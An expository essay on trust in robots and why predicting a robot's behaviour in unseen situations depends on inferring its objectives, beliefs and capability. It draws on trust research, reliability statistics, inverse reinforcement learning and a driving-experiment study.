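# Predicting what a robot will do in new situations, and what trust requires us to know about its inner state

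## Trust, prediction and inner state

People who rely on a robot have usually seen it act in a few situations and must judge from those how it will act in others. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a passenger in a self-driving car that must change lanes quickly to make a right turn. The car suddenly brakes and merges behind another car, because its software rates speeding up and merging in front as unsafe. Passengers expect this if they know that the car gives safety much more weight than speed; otherwise the braking surprises them and may frighten them. Huang and colleagues then studied such cars in a driving experiment, on the premise that people who understand a robot's objectives will better predict what it does in situations they have not seen.

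The first passenger knows a fact about the car's inner state, though she knows nothing specific to this merge and may never have seen the car change lanes in traffic. A system's inner state is whatever inside it shapes its next action: its objective, its beliefs about its surroundings, its capability, its uncertainty and its plan. Huang and colleagues point out that a user need not be able to write down the function the car maximises; a qualitative sense of which aim gives way to which is enough. Psychologists call this a mental model, a working idea that a person uses to predict a system. In principle, she could do without one if she had a list of the car's whole policy, the rule that maps each situation to an action. But people see only a few entries on that list before they meet a new situation, one in which they have not seen the system act.

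### What researchers mean by trust

Some definitions treat trust as an estimate of probability. In the best-known one, from 1988, the sociologist Diego Gambetta proposed that we trust someone when we think they are likely enough to help us, or at least not harm us, that we would consider cooperating with them. The psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna, who studied couples, had proposed a similar definition in 1985. Rempel recalls in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships* that they defined trust as a generalised expectation tied to the subjective probability a person gives to some set of future events.

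Predicting a system confidently is not the same as trusting it, and Rempel has since amended the definition for this reason. A person can be certain that an enemy will do harm, and hardly anyone would call that trust. Rempel now uses "distrust" for confidence in a bad outcome and "low trust" for having no idea what to expect. A cyclist who is sure that a certain model of car will cut her off distrusts that car in this sense. People can also trust a system without being able to predict what it will do next, as most do when they step into a lift without knowing which floor it will serve next.

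A second family of definitions treats trust as a form of willingness. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman wrote in 1995 of the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor or control the other party. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review that later studies of trust in robots still draw on, found this to be the most widely used definition. They define trust slightly differently, as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability, and they place it in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Because this chain separates trust from behaviour, whether people use a machine is an imperfect measure of whether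 they trust it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

Trust can also mean a summary of past experience. Some roboticists want a quantity that a robot can estimate and plan with, so they treat trust as a hidden variable that sums up what a person has seen the robot do and predicts whether the person will rely on it next. Lee and See likewise call trust history-dependent. This notion is easy to compute with, but it does not cover new situations until someone adds a rule for how much experience of one task should count towards another.

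The definitions overlap enough to support a working definition of trust as a person's willingness to depend on a system, based on an expectation of how it will act. Because the expectation is about the system, it can be right or wrong, and researchers can check it by measuring prediction accuracy, which is how often someone correctly says what the system will do.

### Handing over the task

Delegation is the decision to let the system act instead of acting oneself. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) distinguish degrees of delegation by how much the person leaves open. An operator can order single movements, such as a left or right turn. She can call up a standard procedure, such as a blanket search of an area. Or she can name only the goal and let the robot work out how to reach it. The more she leaves open, the better the robot can adapt to changed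 circumstances, and the more often it will do something she did not foresee. Kox and colleagues give the example of a drone that changes course to avoid a collision without informing its operator. The operator cannot explain the deviation and may take manual control, even though the drone was right to change course.

Trust is calibrated when it is high where the system does well and low where it does badly. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the system can do. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of the system's capability, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

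A single overall level of trust can hide differences across functions and over time. Lee and See use the term "specificity" for how closely a person's trust follows the particular function and moment in question. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car handles 98 of 100 merges well in dry daylight and 70 of 100 in heavy rain. A passenger who has ridden only in dry daylight expects 98 everywhere, because no ride has given her a reason to think otherwise. Her trust is calibrated in those conditions, but she overtrusts the car in heavy rain.

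### What trust rests on

Two passengers can trust a car equally but on different grounds. Research on trust in machines took its first list of grounds from research on couples. In 1985, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna distinguished predictability, which concerns a partner's specific behaviour; dependability, which concerns the partner's stable dispositions; and faith, a sense of security about the partner's motives. They argued that a relationship moves through these in order as it matures. Later writers built heavily on the study, but Rempel now describes it as seriously under-powered and its results as preliminary.

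Bonnie Muir applied the sequence to automation in papers of 1987 and 1994. She argued that operators would first trust a machine because they could predict it, then because they had found it dependable, and finally on faith. Lee and See report that when Muir and Neville Moray tested this in 1996, the order was reversed, with faith important early on and predictability last. Lee and See attribute the reversal to the information operators had. A new operator has almost no record of the machine's performance but may well have read a description of its purpose, and Muir and Moray had provided one.

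Even the reversed order has not replicated well. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the 1996 experiment with a simulated milk-pasteurising plant, first with 12 male students and later with engineering students, and ran a related study on partly automated driving. Participants rated the system on each of the three grounds and on trust overall. Dependability ratings generally predicted overall trust best, from the early trials to the late ones. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, also report from a pasteuriser replication that faith was not the best predictor, but the two works share a lead researcher and a task, so they are not fully independent. It seems safest to assume that the three grounds may be present in any order, as Lee and See also recommend.

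Their own version of the list has three bases of trust in automation, which they take from work by John Lee and Moray in 1992. Performance is what the automation does, now and in its past operation. Process is how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it within that intent. The bases line up roughly with the older lists:

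| Lee and See | Rempel, Holmes and Zanna | Mayer, Davis and Schoorman | What a passenger might know about the merging car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Predictability | Ability | It has merged safely on each of twenty trips |
| Process | Dependability | Integrity | It merges in front only if the gap exceeds a set margin |
| Purpose | Faith | Benevolence | Its makers built it to carry passengers safely in town |

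A robot's past performance helps predict what it will do in a new situation only to the extent that the situation resembles those already seen. A passenger who has watched a self-driving car merge safely into light traffic twenty times still does not know what it will do when the gap is short. Understanding the process by which the car decides helps more, because a passenger who knows its rule about gaps can apply that rule to a gap she has never seen. Lee and See describe how people infer the mechanism from observed performance, and estimate performance from their understanding of the mechanism. A passenger who does both can use the merges she has seen to predict one she has not, though she may infer the wrong mechanism from them.

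Knowing a robot's purpose helps predict its behaviour in the widest range of situations, but in the least detail. A passenger who knows that a car's makers meant it to be safe still doesn't know how many seconds it will give up for an extra metre of distance. The software may also pursue something other than what its designers intended. Lee and See (2004) held that automation has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers. Huang and colleagues place the objective in the robot, as a function that it maximises and that engineers may have written by hand or had it learn. A learned function is not guaranteed to match the car's advertised purpose, but the car will use that function to decide how to merge.

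Faith is the only ground for trust that is explicitly about situations nobody has seen. One item in the 1985 questionnaire for couples is about feeling secure with the partner when facing unknown new situations, and Muir's question for operators is about the system's ability to cope with future states. But a high score measures how secure a person feels, and a person can feel secure while knowing nothing about the system. Similarly, ratings of predictability measure how well people think they can predict a machine, not how accurately they predict it.

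Beliefs about motives seem to shape how trust changes. In a study that followed couples over two years, Rempel and a student, Paul Miller, found that the outcome of a conflict mattered less for later trust than whether people read good motives into their partner's behaviour, even bad behaviour. The finding is about trust between people, and it doesn't show whether those who saw good motives were right. But it suggests that people's trust depends on the motives they infer from behaviour, and not only on whether outcomes are good or bad.

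### Signs, hidden qualities and the kinds of inner state

In 2013, Rino Falcone, Cristiano Castelfranchi and two co-authors introduced terms for this guessing. *Artificial Trust as a Tool in Human-AI Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) summarises their distinction between an agent's internal qualities, its krypta, and the observable signs of those qualities, its manifesta. Someone deciding whether to trust the agent needs to know about its krypta but sees only its manifesta. In the opening example, the hard braking is one of the manifesta, and the priority of safety over speed is part of the krypta.

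Centeio Jorge and colleagues apply the distinction to software that has to judge its human teammates. They had 54 people collect products in a simulated supermarket with artificial agents, and concluded that an agent can form a view of a person's ability, benevolence and integrity from behaviour. But people's strategies also varied with the effort and reward involved, so an observer who ignores these may credit or blame the wrong quality. For example, yielding on a nearly empty road is weak evidence of a car's benevolence, because the car gives up little by doing so.

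A person can also infer the hidden qualities from the category something belongs to. Lee and See note that people trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation the role requires. Someone who boards an unfamiliar driverless taxi may likewise trust it because of its brand or licence. Such trust forms quickly, but Lee and See warn that it can collapse in abnormal situations, where assurances about normal operation no longer hold.

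For a robot, the hidden qualities that bear on prediction fall into five kinds.

- The objective is what the system is trying to achieve and how it trades one aim against another. The merging car trades speed against safety. Some studies call this the robot's intention.
- A robot's belief is what it currently represents as true of its surroundings, whether or not it is true. A robot vacuum cleaner whose map still shows a closed door will leave the bedroom dirty although someone opened the door an hour ago.
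- Capability is how likely the system is to succeed at what it attempts. A kitchen robot may lift a plastic bottle nearly every time and drop a wet glass every third time, while reaching for both in exactly the same way.
- Uncertainty is how unsure the system is, about the world or about its own next step. A delivery robot that cannot tell a plastic bag from a stone may slow down for either.
- The plan is the sequence of actions that the system has settled on for now. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2020), a paper on design principles for autonomous systems, likens the display of a plan to a driver's turn signal: a self-driving car could indicate from far off that it will stop at a crosswalk, and an industrial robot could announce its next steps so that people can work more safely close to it.

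These kinds of inner state differ in how long knowledge of them stays useful. A car's objective usually stays the same from one street to the next, and so does its capability as long as conditions are similar. Its beliefs, uncertainty and plans can change within a second, so predicting from them requires fresh information each time. The kinds also act together to determine behavior. A cautious car that has failed to detect a cyclist will drive as if the lane were empty, so a passenger who knows only that the car is cautious will wrongly predict what it does.

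## The formal argument: why one observed action leaves the next one open

People ride in lifts and fly in aircraft without knowing much about how they work, and they are mostly right to. A sceptic could conclude that trust in a robot requires only a good track record. The passenger in the merging car would then need to know only how often cars of this type have merged without trouble, without needing a view about the car's objective or beliefs. Safety engineers often reason this way. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) notes that "proven in use" arguments are part of established standards for safety-critical systems. A track record also has an advantage over any theory about the car's inner state, because it includes failures whose causes nobody has thought of.

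### How much a clean record shows

Suppose that a car fails at each merge with the same unknown probability p, and that the outcome of one merge has no bearing on the next. The car will then complete n merges without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% bound is the largest p at which a clean record still has a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

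After one success, the upper bound on the failure rate is 95%. A passenger who has seen one safe merge cannot rule out, at this level of confidence, that the car fails at 19 merges out of 20. Twenty safe merges lower the bound to about 14%, and 300 lower it to about 1%.

For long records, the bound is roughly 3/n. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, derives this shortcut by taking logarithms. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Surgeons were then reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications, and Eypasch and colleagues wanted to remind readers that a complication absent from a series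 can still happen to the next patient.

As Zhao and colleagues explain, the 95% means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the car has a 95% chance of being safe. To calculate that chance, an assessor needs a prior, a view of how likely each failure rate was before the test. When a record contains no failures, the answer can depend heavily on that prior.

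Cars drive a great deal, so the bound soon becomes small, but whether it becomes small enough depends on how rare the failure has to be. Zhao and colleagues use one death per 10 billion miles as an example of a target that self-driving cars might reach. By the 3/n rule, showing this from driving alone would take about 30 billion miles without a death. When they wrote, Waymo, one of the main developers, had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads.

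The derivation also assumed that the merges are independent. If a fault affects either all of a car's trips or none of them, 300 clean trips provide no more evidence than one, and the bound goes back up to 95%. Real cases lie in between, and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends this kind of analysis to them. For example, a passenger who takes the same quiet road to work each day may get less evidence from her trips than she would from the same number of independent ones.

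### When the mix of situations changes

The other assumption, a constant failure probability, matters more for new situations. A car's overall failure rate is the average of its failure probabilities in each type of situation, weighted by how often each type comes up. A clean record bounds this average only for the mix of situations the car has already driven in, so the failure rate could exceed that bound if the mix changes.

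A hypothetical car fails to merge whenever the gap in traffic is short, and only then. On its usual routes, one merge in 1,000 has a short gap, so its failure rate is 0.1%, and it has a 74% chance of completing 300 merges without a failure. If its owner then moves to a city where half of all merges have short gaps, the car will fail at half its merges, even though its earlier record is genuine and the car hasn't changed.

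If no type of situation becomes more than c times as common as it was, the overall failure rate cannot grow by more than a factor of c, because it is an average over types of situation and no term in that average grows by more than c. In the example, c is 500 and the original failure rate is 1%, so the upper bound is 500%, which rules nothing out. For a type of situation that never came up before, there is no finite c. The passenger's question is often about a situation of this type, so the track record cannot answer it, however long the record is.

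An old record can still help if there is separate reason to think that the new conditions are no harder. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much it helps for a car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. In their numerical example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of the mix in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer, so they assume 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter. To avoid overstating the car's safety, they report the least favourable result across all priors that fit their assumptions.

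With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, their method gives 84% confidence that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to 90%. They estimate that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows.

So the winter record supports some conclusion about summer, but only if we assume that summer is no worse, which the record cannot establish. Weather and traffic statistics can show that rain is rarer in summer, but that makes the car safer only if rain is one of the things that make this car fail. A car whose cameras handle rain well but glare badly could do worse in summer, even if a human driver would find the season easier. We therefore need to know something about the car's capability to decide which scenarios are adverse.

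### A worked example: the car that brakes

A passenger has to infer the car's hidden qualities from what it does. *Trust as Extended Control* (Schoeller, Miller and colleagues, 2021) calls this position "epistemic vulnerability". Bayes' theorem lets us calculate how much the passenger can learn from the car's actions. The figures in the following example are invented for illustration.

A car needs to change lanes, the gap in the next lane is short, and the car brakes instead of merging. Its passenger considers three explanations. The car may be defensive, meaning it can merge but gives safety much more weight than speed. It may be aggressive, meaning it can merge and gives speed more weight, but happened to brake this time. Or it may be unable to merge in traffic. Before the car braked, she thought these were equally likely.

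| The car is | Probability before | Chance that it brakes at a short gap | Probability after it brakes | Chance that it merges into a large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Aggressive | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Incapable | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

She gets the fourth column by multiplying each prior probability by the chance of braking and dividing by the total, so that the three results add up to one. The car then comes to a new scene with a large gap. She puts the probability that it will merge at 0.45 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.45 × 0.10, or about 57%.

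Before the car braked, the same sum gave a 67% chance that it would merge at a large gap. The passenger can now nearly rule out that the car is aggressive, but she is less sure than before whether it will merge. Her forecast would rise to 95% if she learned that the car is defensive and capable, and fall to 10% if she learned that it is incapable. Her current forecast of 57% reflects her uncertainty about which of the three cars she is in, since none of them would merge 57% of the time.

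Watching the car brake at more short gaps doesn't help much. After a second braking, the forecast falls to about 54%, and after a hundred it settles near 53%. The defensive car and the incapable car brake equally often at short gaps, so the passenger can't tell them apart however many short gaps she sees. But if the car merges into a single large gap, her forecast for the next large gap rises from 57% to 88%. How much she learns depends much more on whether her explanations predict different actions in the scene she is watching than on how many scenes she watches.

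The passenger learns nothing on an empty road. All three cars keep to their lane and drive at the speed limit, so what she sees is equally probable under each explanation and her forecast doesn't change. Huang and colleagues make the same point about a car on a clear highway, which behaves identically however it trades off speed against distance from other cars. A thousand miles of this would count in full towards the car's track record but wouldn't change her forecast of the next merge.

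They also mention a car that changes lanes with no other car nearby. In their setting, which assumes that the car can do what it attempts, this scene reveals nothing about the car's objective. In the three-car example, it would reveal quite a lot about the car's capability, because an incapable car might get the lane change wrong. A scene can therefore be uninformative about one part of the inner state and informative about another.

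The passenger also doesn't need to know every part for every forecast. For the large gap, she only needs to know that the car is capable, because both capable cars merge into it 95% of the time. For another short gap, she also needs to know the car's objective, because the defensive car would brake 90% of the time and the aggressive car only 20%.

The obvious weakness of this example is that someone had to choose the numbers. Suppose the passenger had begun with only a 2% suspicion that the car was incapable, because regulators had tested its lane changes, and had split the rest equally between the other two explanations. After the same braking, her forecast for the large gap would have been 92%. That high forecast would be due mostly to the testing, which supports the case for relying on track records. But the testing justified the 2% because it covered merging in traffic, where an incapable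 car would have failed, and tests on an empty road would not have justified it.

### Many objectives fit the same behaviour

Research on inverse reinforcement learning suggests that the three-car example illustrates a general limit of observation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead tries to infer the reward function from observed behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2021) give an example close to the merging car, in which a program uses recorded trajectories from freeway entry ramps to learn how a typical driver values safety and speed.

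In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and found that this set is typically large. Suppose, for example, that a car weighs seconds lost against metres of distance from other cars, and that braking would lose 4 seconds and gain 10 metres. If the car brakes, it must value each metre at 0.4 seconds or more, but the value could be 0.5 or 50. In another scene, braking would lose 12 seconds for the same 10 metres, so the car will brake only if it values each metre at 1.2 seconds or more. Seeing the car brake in the first scene therefore isn't enough to predict whether it will brake in the second, even though the passenger knows that the car acts optimally and knows exactly which two things it weighs.

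Ng and Russell's general condition has the same form. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the observed policy, Pₐ the same matrix if the agent always takes action a, R the reward for each state, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

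The term (I − γP)⁻¹R is the agent's expected total discounted reward from each state if it keeps to its policy. The condition holds when switching to another action for one step, then returning to the policy, never increases that total. For a known policy and environment, this gives a set of linear inequalities in R, like the earlier one about metres and seconds. These inequalities limit the possible reward functions but rarely leave only one.

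Ng and Russell proposed rules of thumb for picking one candidate from the region, such as preferring the reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. These rules select a reward function, but the observed behaviour gives no reason to think it is the true one. Their characterisation assumes that the agent acts optimally and that the observer knows the environment. In the simplest version, the observer also knows the entire policy, but Ng and Russell also treat the case where the observer sees only a limited set of trajectories.

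Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much of this ambiguity goes away if the observer can watch the same agent in several environments. Some of it always remains, because doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves the agent's choices the same in every environment. This is harmless for prediction. Observation also can't rule out a reward of zero everywhere, since any behaviour is optimal for an agent that is indifferent to everything. A passenger would dismiss this possibility as improbable, because an indifferent car is unlikely to drive consistently by accident, but the optimality condition alone doesn't exclude it.

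The rest of the ambiguity comes from having seen too few environments, and observing the agent in the right new ones removes it. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at a square y that lies on the way. In one maze with the walls rearranged, the agent's behaviour shows that y has value of its own. In another, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows roughly how much less y is worth.

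Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can set up any environment can learn approximately how much an agent values each state, relative to the others, from a small number of environments. The observer first makes the agent choose between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and halves the list of candidates for the best state each round. The same procedure finds the worst state. For each remaining state, the observer offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is close to indifferent. With 100 states and a precision of one part in 100, this takes roughly 20 environments. Going from 100 states to 200 adds only a few more.

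No passenger can rearrange a city in this way, and Amin and Singh acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic. They also study an observer who can only add or remove walls in a ten-by-ten maze, where one square is worth 10 points, five are worth 1, and the rest are worth nothing. They tried a standard method with many settings, on one maze at a time, and even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average. Their own algorithm uses a series of mazes, choosing each one to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as it can, and they report that this works well for finding the true rewards.

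Both the mazes and the proof assume that the agent acts optimally and has the same reward function in every environment. The incapable car from the worked example violates the first assumption. An observer who thinks every car drives optimally will interpret this car's braking as extreme caution and expect it to merge once the gap is large enough.

### When the planning may be flawed

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent acts well. Their paper is about machines inferring what humans want, but the same mathematics applies when humans watch machines. They describe an agent as a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. They also assume that the observer knows the agent's complete policy and has a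 complete description of the environment, which is more than any passenger could have.

An observer cannot work out the reward function from the policy alone. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can ignore rewards and always output the observed policy. Another possibility is that every reward has the opposite sign from the true one, and the planner reverses the signs back before it plans. This pair produces the same behaviour as the true planner and reward function in every situation. An observer could therefore watch a car forever without learning whether it pursues safety competently or pursues danger and always chooses exactly the wrong actions for achieving it.

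Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, gives little reason to reject the second car, even though most people would reject it as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function together. Reversing signs takes only a few extra symbols, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The planner that ignores rewards is also simple by this measure, because any explanation of a policy has to contain the information needed to produce that policy, and this one contains almost nothing else.

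The argument has limits, partly because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, which they define by how briefly a language can express a few basic operations. They show that, in such a language, simplicity doesn't favour the true reward function over its opposite, and that degenerate explanations are among the simplest. They also argue that the explanation people find sensible is clearly more complex than the degenerate ones, but they leave this as a conjecture.

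Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments for the conjecture concern people, who have many biases that are hard to specify. The arguments may apply less well to a robot with a planner that engineers wrote and documented. Those engineers can also read the planner's code, which Armstrong and Mindermann's observer cannot do.

An observer who knows a robot's whole policy for an environment can predict every action there without knowing the reward function. But telling the robot's goals from its flaws helps with prediction when one changes and the other doesn't. Suppose two cars have braked at every short gap so far, one out of caution and the other because of a fault in its planning software. If the manufacturer applies the same repair to both cars, the cautious one will keep braking and the other will start to merge. An observer who knew only their original policies could not have predicted this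 difference.

People still judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions cannot come from observation alone. In the three-car example, the prior probabilities and the chances of braking were assumptions of this kind.

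### Beliefs and goals as cheap predictors

The philosopher Daniel Dennett built his account of how people predict things around one such assumption, rationality. He distinguished three stances. From the physical stance, a person predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she assumes that it will work as its designers intended. From the intentional stance, which gave Dennett's 1987 book its title, she treats the thing as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expects it to do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true.

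Dennett's standard example was a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its next move from the currents in its circuits, and few could from its program, but a decent player can often do so by assuming that it wants to win and will find a good move. The same three ways of predicting apply to the merging car. We can use physics to calculate its braking distance, and a manual might give the smallest gap its software accepts. A passenger who has neither figure can still expect the car to brake by assuming that it wants to turn right, puts safety first and judges the gap too short.

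The intentional stance is efficient because a few facts cover many situations. Ten features that are each present or absent give 1,024 possible traffic scenes, and a full list of the car's policy needs an entry for every one. A passenger who knows how the car trades time against distance can work out most of the entries when she needs them. For much the same reason, researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often look for the reward function instead of copying the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann write that the reward function is usually a more succinct and robust description of a task than the policy.

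The intentional stance takes less work but is riskier, as Dennett acknowledged. The design stance fails if the thing is broken, and the intentional stance fails if it isn't rational enough. In the three-car example, a passenger who takes the intentional stance without reservation will treat the braking as caution and forecast a 95% chance of merging into the large gap. If the car is incapable, the true chance is 10%. To catch the mistake, she needs the design stance, or at least some evidence about whether the car can merge. So beliefs and goals predict what a system will do in new situations only if it is competent enough to act on them.

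### Páez's worry about readable robots

In *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*, the philosopher Andrés Páez raises a different objection. He doubts that engineers should encourage "mindreading", by which he means explaining and predicting a robot's behavior by attributing mental states to it. He finds Dennett's notion of rationality too loose, and he points out that people regularly predict one another without relying on it. For example, someone who knows the common errors in reasoning about probability can predict the wrong answers most people will give. Robots that run on deep learning can also depart from rationality, and they inherit biases from their training.

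Páez's main concern is that features which make a robot easier to interpret as having a mind can make the real causes of its decisions harder to see. He gives the example of "AI rationalization", a technique from 2018 in which a program explains a machine's action as if a human had performed it. Its developers wanted quick explanations that would satisfy ordinary users, and they did not claim that these matched the machine's decision process. By contrast, a live display of a robot's internal states can show what drives its decisions, but Páez thinks it makes the robot harder to see as having a mind like ours. He concludes that the two aims tend to conflict, though he doesn't claim that they are incompatible in principle.

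To test this with the braking car, suppose it announces, "I'm waiting for a safer gap", and that its software produces this sentence whenever the car brakes, whatever the cause. The defensive, aggressive and incapable cars are then equally likely to say it. A passenger who knew this would leave her forecast for the large gap at 57%. A passenger who believed the sentence would raise hers to 95%, which is badly wrong if the car is incapable. Páez is right about this case, because the announcement makes the car easier to read as a mind but makes a passenger who believes it worse at predicting what the car will do.

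Now suppose the software checks what caused the braking. It produces the sentence 90% of the time if the car is defensive and 5% of the time if it is either of the other two types. When the passenger hears it, her forecast should rise to about 91%. The sentence is the same as before, so the harm in the first case came from the missing link between the sentence and the cause of the braking, not from the mental vocabulary. This doesn't refute Páez, who was worried about explanations that lack the link, but it suggests that his trade-off is less general than it looks, because a robot can describe its actual objective in everyday language.

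Páez finds the evidence too thin to decide whether people see robots as having minds, or whether they trust robots more when they do. Studies based on self-reports may suggest the idea to participants, and brain-imaging studies have produced conflicting results. He also cites a 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues, who found that a robot's characteristics, above all its performance, had the largest influence on how much people trusted it. This may support the view that a track record is enough for trust, but it doesn't show what makes predictions accurate.

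Páez would decide case by case how much opacity to tolerate, based on how useful mindreading is to the person involved and how much harm a mistake could do. A friendly sentence about safer gaps doesn't help an engineer debug the car. The user of a companion robot may be content never to learn how it chooses its words, but the clinic that supplies it to vulnerable patients should find out. The passenger doesn't need the details of the planning software, but she does need an explanation that an incapable car would be unlikely to give.

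## Experiments in which people watch a robot and predict its next choice

An informative scene is useful only if the person watching it draws the right conclusion. The passenger in the three-car example applied Bayes' theorem without error, which few real passengers do. Several research groups have therefore shown people a robot in some scenes and tested what they expect it to do in others. The driving experiment by Huang and colleagues is closest to the passenger's problem because participants had to predict what a car would do in traffic scenes they had never seen it in.

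### Teaching a car's objective with examples

Huang and colleagues gave a simulated car an objective in the form of a weighted sum. The software rates every trajectory open to the car, meaning its path and speed over time, on five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, departure from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal. With φ for the features and θ for their weights, the reward for a trajectory is

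R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + θ₃φ₃ + θ₄φ₄ + θ₅φ₅,

and the car follows whichever trajectory has the highest reward. The weights in the experiment were −64, −0.1, −1, −0.1 and −0.5, all negative because each feature is a cost. The first is hard to compare with the others, since Huang and colleagues rescaled only the other four features to run from 0 to 1. They describe the resulting car as not overly cautious about keeping its distance.

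A person watching the car doesn't know the weights. Huang and colleagues model her as someone who knows which features matter, starts with a prior over the possible sets of weights, and updates it after each trajectory ξ that she sees:

P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(ξ₁ | θ) × … × P(ξₙ | θ).

The difficult part is P(ξ | θ), the probability she gives to a trajectory if the car has the weights θ. Under exact inference, this is 1 if no other trajectory would earn more reward with those weights, and 0 otherwise. If the car leaves 3.1 metres when it passes another car, an observer using exact inference permanently rules out any weights that would have made it leave 3.0 metres.

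People can't judge trajectories this finely, so Huang and colleagues also built models of approximate inference. In some, the observer keeps any set of weights whose best trajectory lies within a distance τ of the one she saw. In others, she keeps every set of weights but multiplies the probability of each by e^(−λd), which shrinks as the distance d grows. The distance can be the difference in reward, the average physical gap between the two trajectories, or whether they follow the same strategy, such as merging in front of the other car or behind it. With the strategy measure, both update rules give the same result, so there are five approximate models.

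A teaching program then uses one of these models to choose examples from 21,216 highway scenes. It first picks the scene that would most raise the probability the observer assigns to the true weights. It then keeps adding the scene that would raise that probability most, stopping at ten scenes or when no further scene helps. For an exact observer, it stopped after one scene, because every other candidate set of weights would have produced at least a slightly different trajectory in that scene. So one well-chosen scene can remove most of the ambiguity about a car's objective, but only for someone who knows the relevant features and can measure trajectories perfectly.

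### What the participants predicted

Each scene had three lanes and one other car. In three types of scene, the car had to choose between two ways of responding to the other car. In the first, it could merge in front of the other car or behind it. In the second, the other car was ahead, and it could follow or pass. In the third, the other car was close behind, and it could change lanes or speed up. In a fourth type, it could reach its goal without interacting with the other car.

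Huang and colleagues recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 161 who could afterwards name the car's two possible goals. Each person saw the examples for one observer model and then six new scenes, one for each strategy in the three types with interaction. Each scene came with four candidate trajectories, two per strategy. Participants picked the one they thought best matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct choice scored the confidence rating and a wrong choice scored minus that rating, so random guessing with full confidence would average −3.5.

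The number of examples had almost no correlation with performance (r = 0.03, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). Huang and colleagues take this to suggest that the quality of examples matters more than the quantity. That fits the three-car example, where the passenger learned little more from a hundred short gaps than from one. But the researchers didn't vary the number separately. Each teaching program produced its own number of examples and chose its own scenes, so differences between the scenes could have hidden a benefit of seeing more examples.

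They then compared the best approximate model, which used the physical gap between trajectories and a fixed threshold, with other ways of choosing examples. One alternative used eight random scenes to represent what a passenger might happen to encounter. Another added "coverage", which ensures that the examples include every strategy the car can adopt. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two ways of choosing were equally good.

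| Examples that did better on average | Compared with | p |
|---|---|---|
| Best approximate model | Exact inference | 0.025 |
| Best approximate model | Random scenes | 0.23 |
| Random scenes with coverage | Random scenes | 0.159 |
| Best approximate model with coverage | Random scenes | 0.049 |

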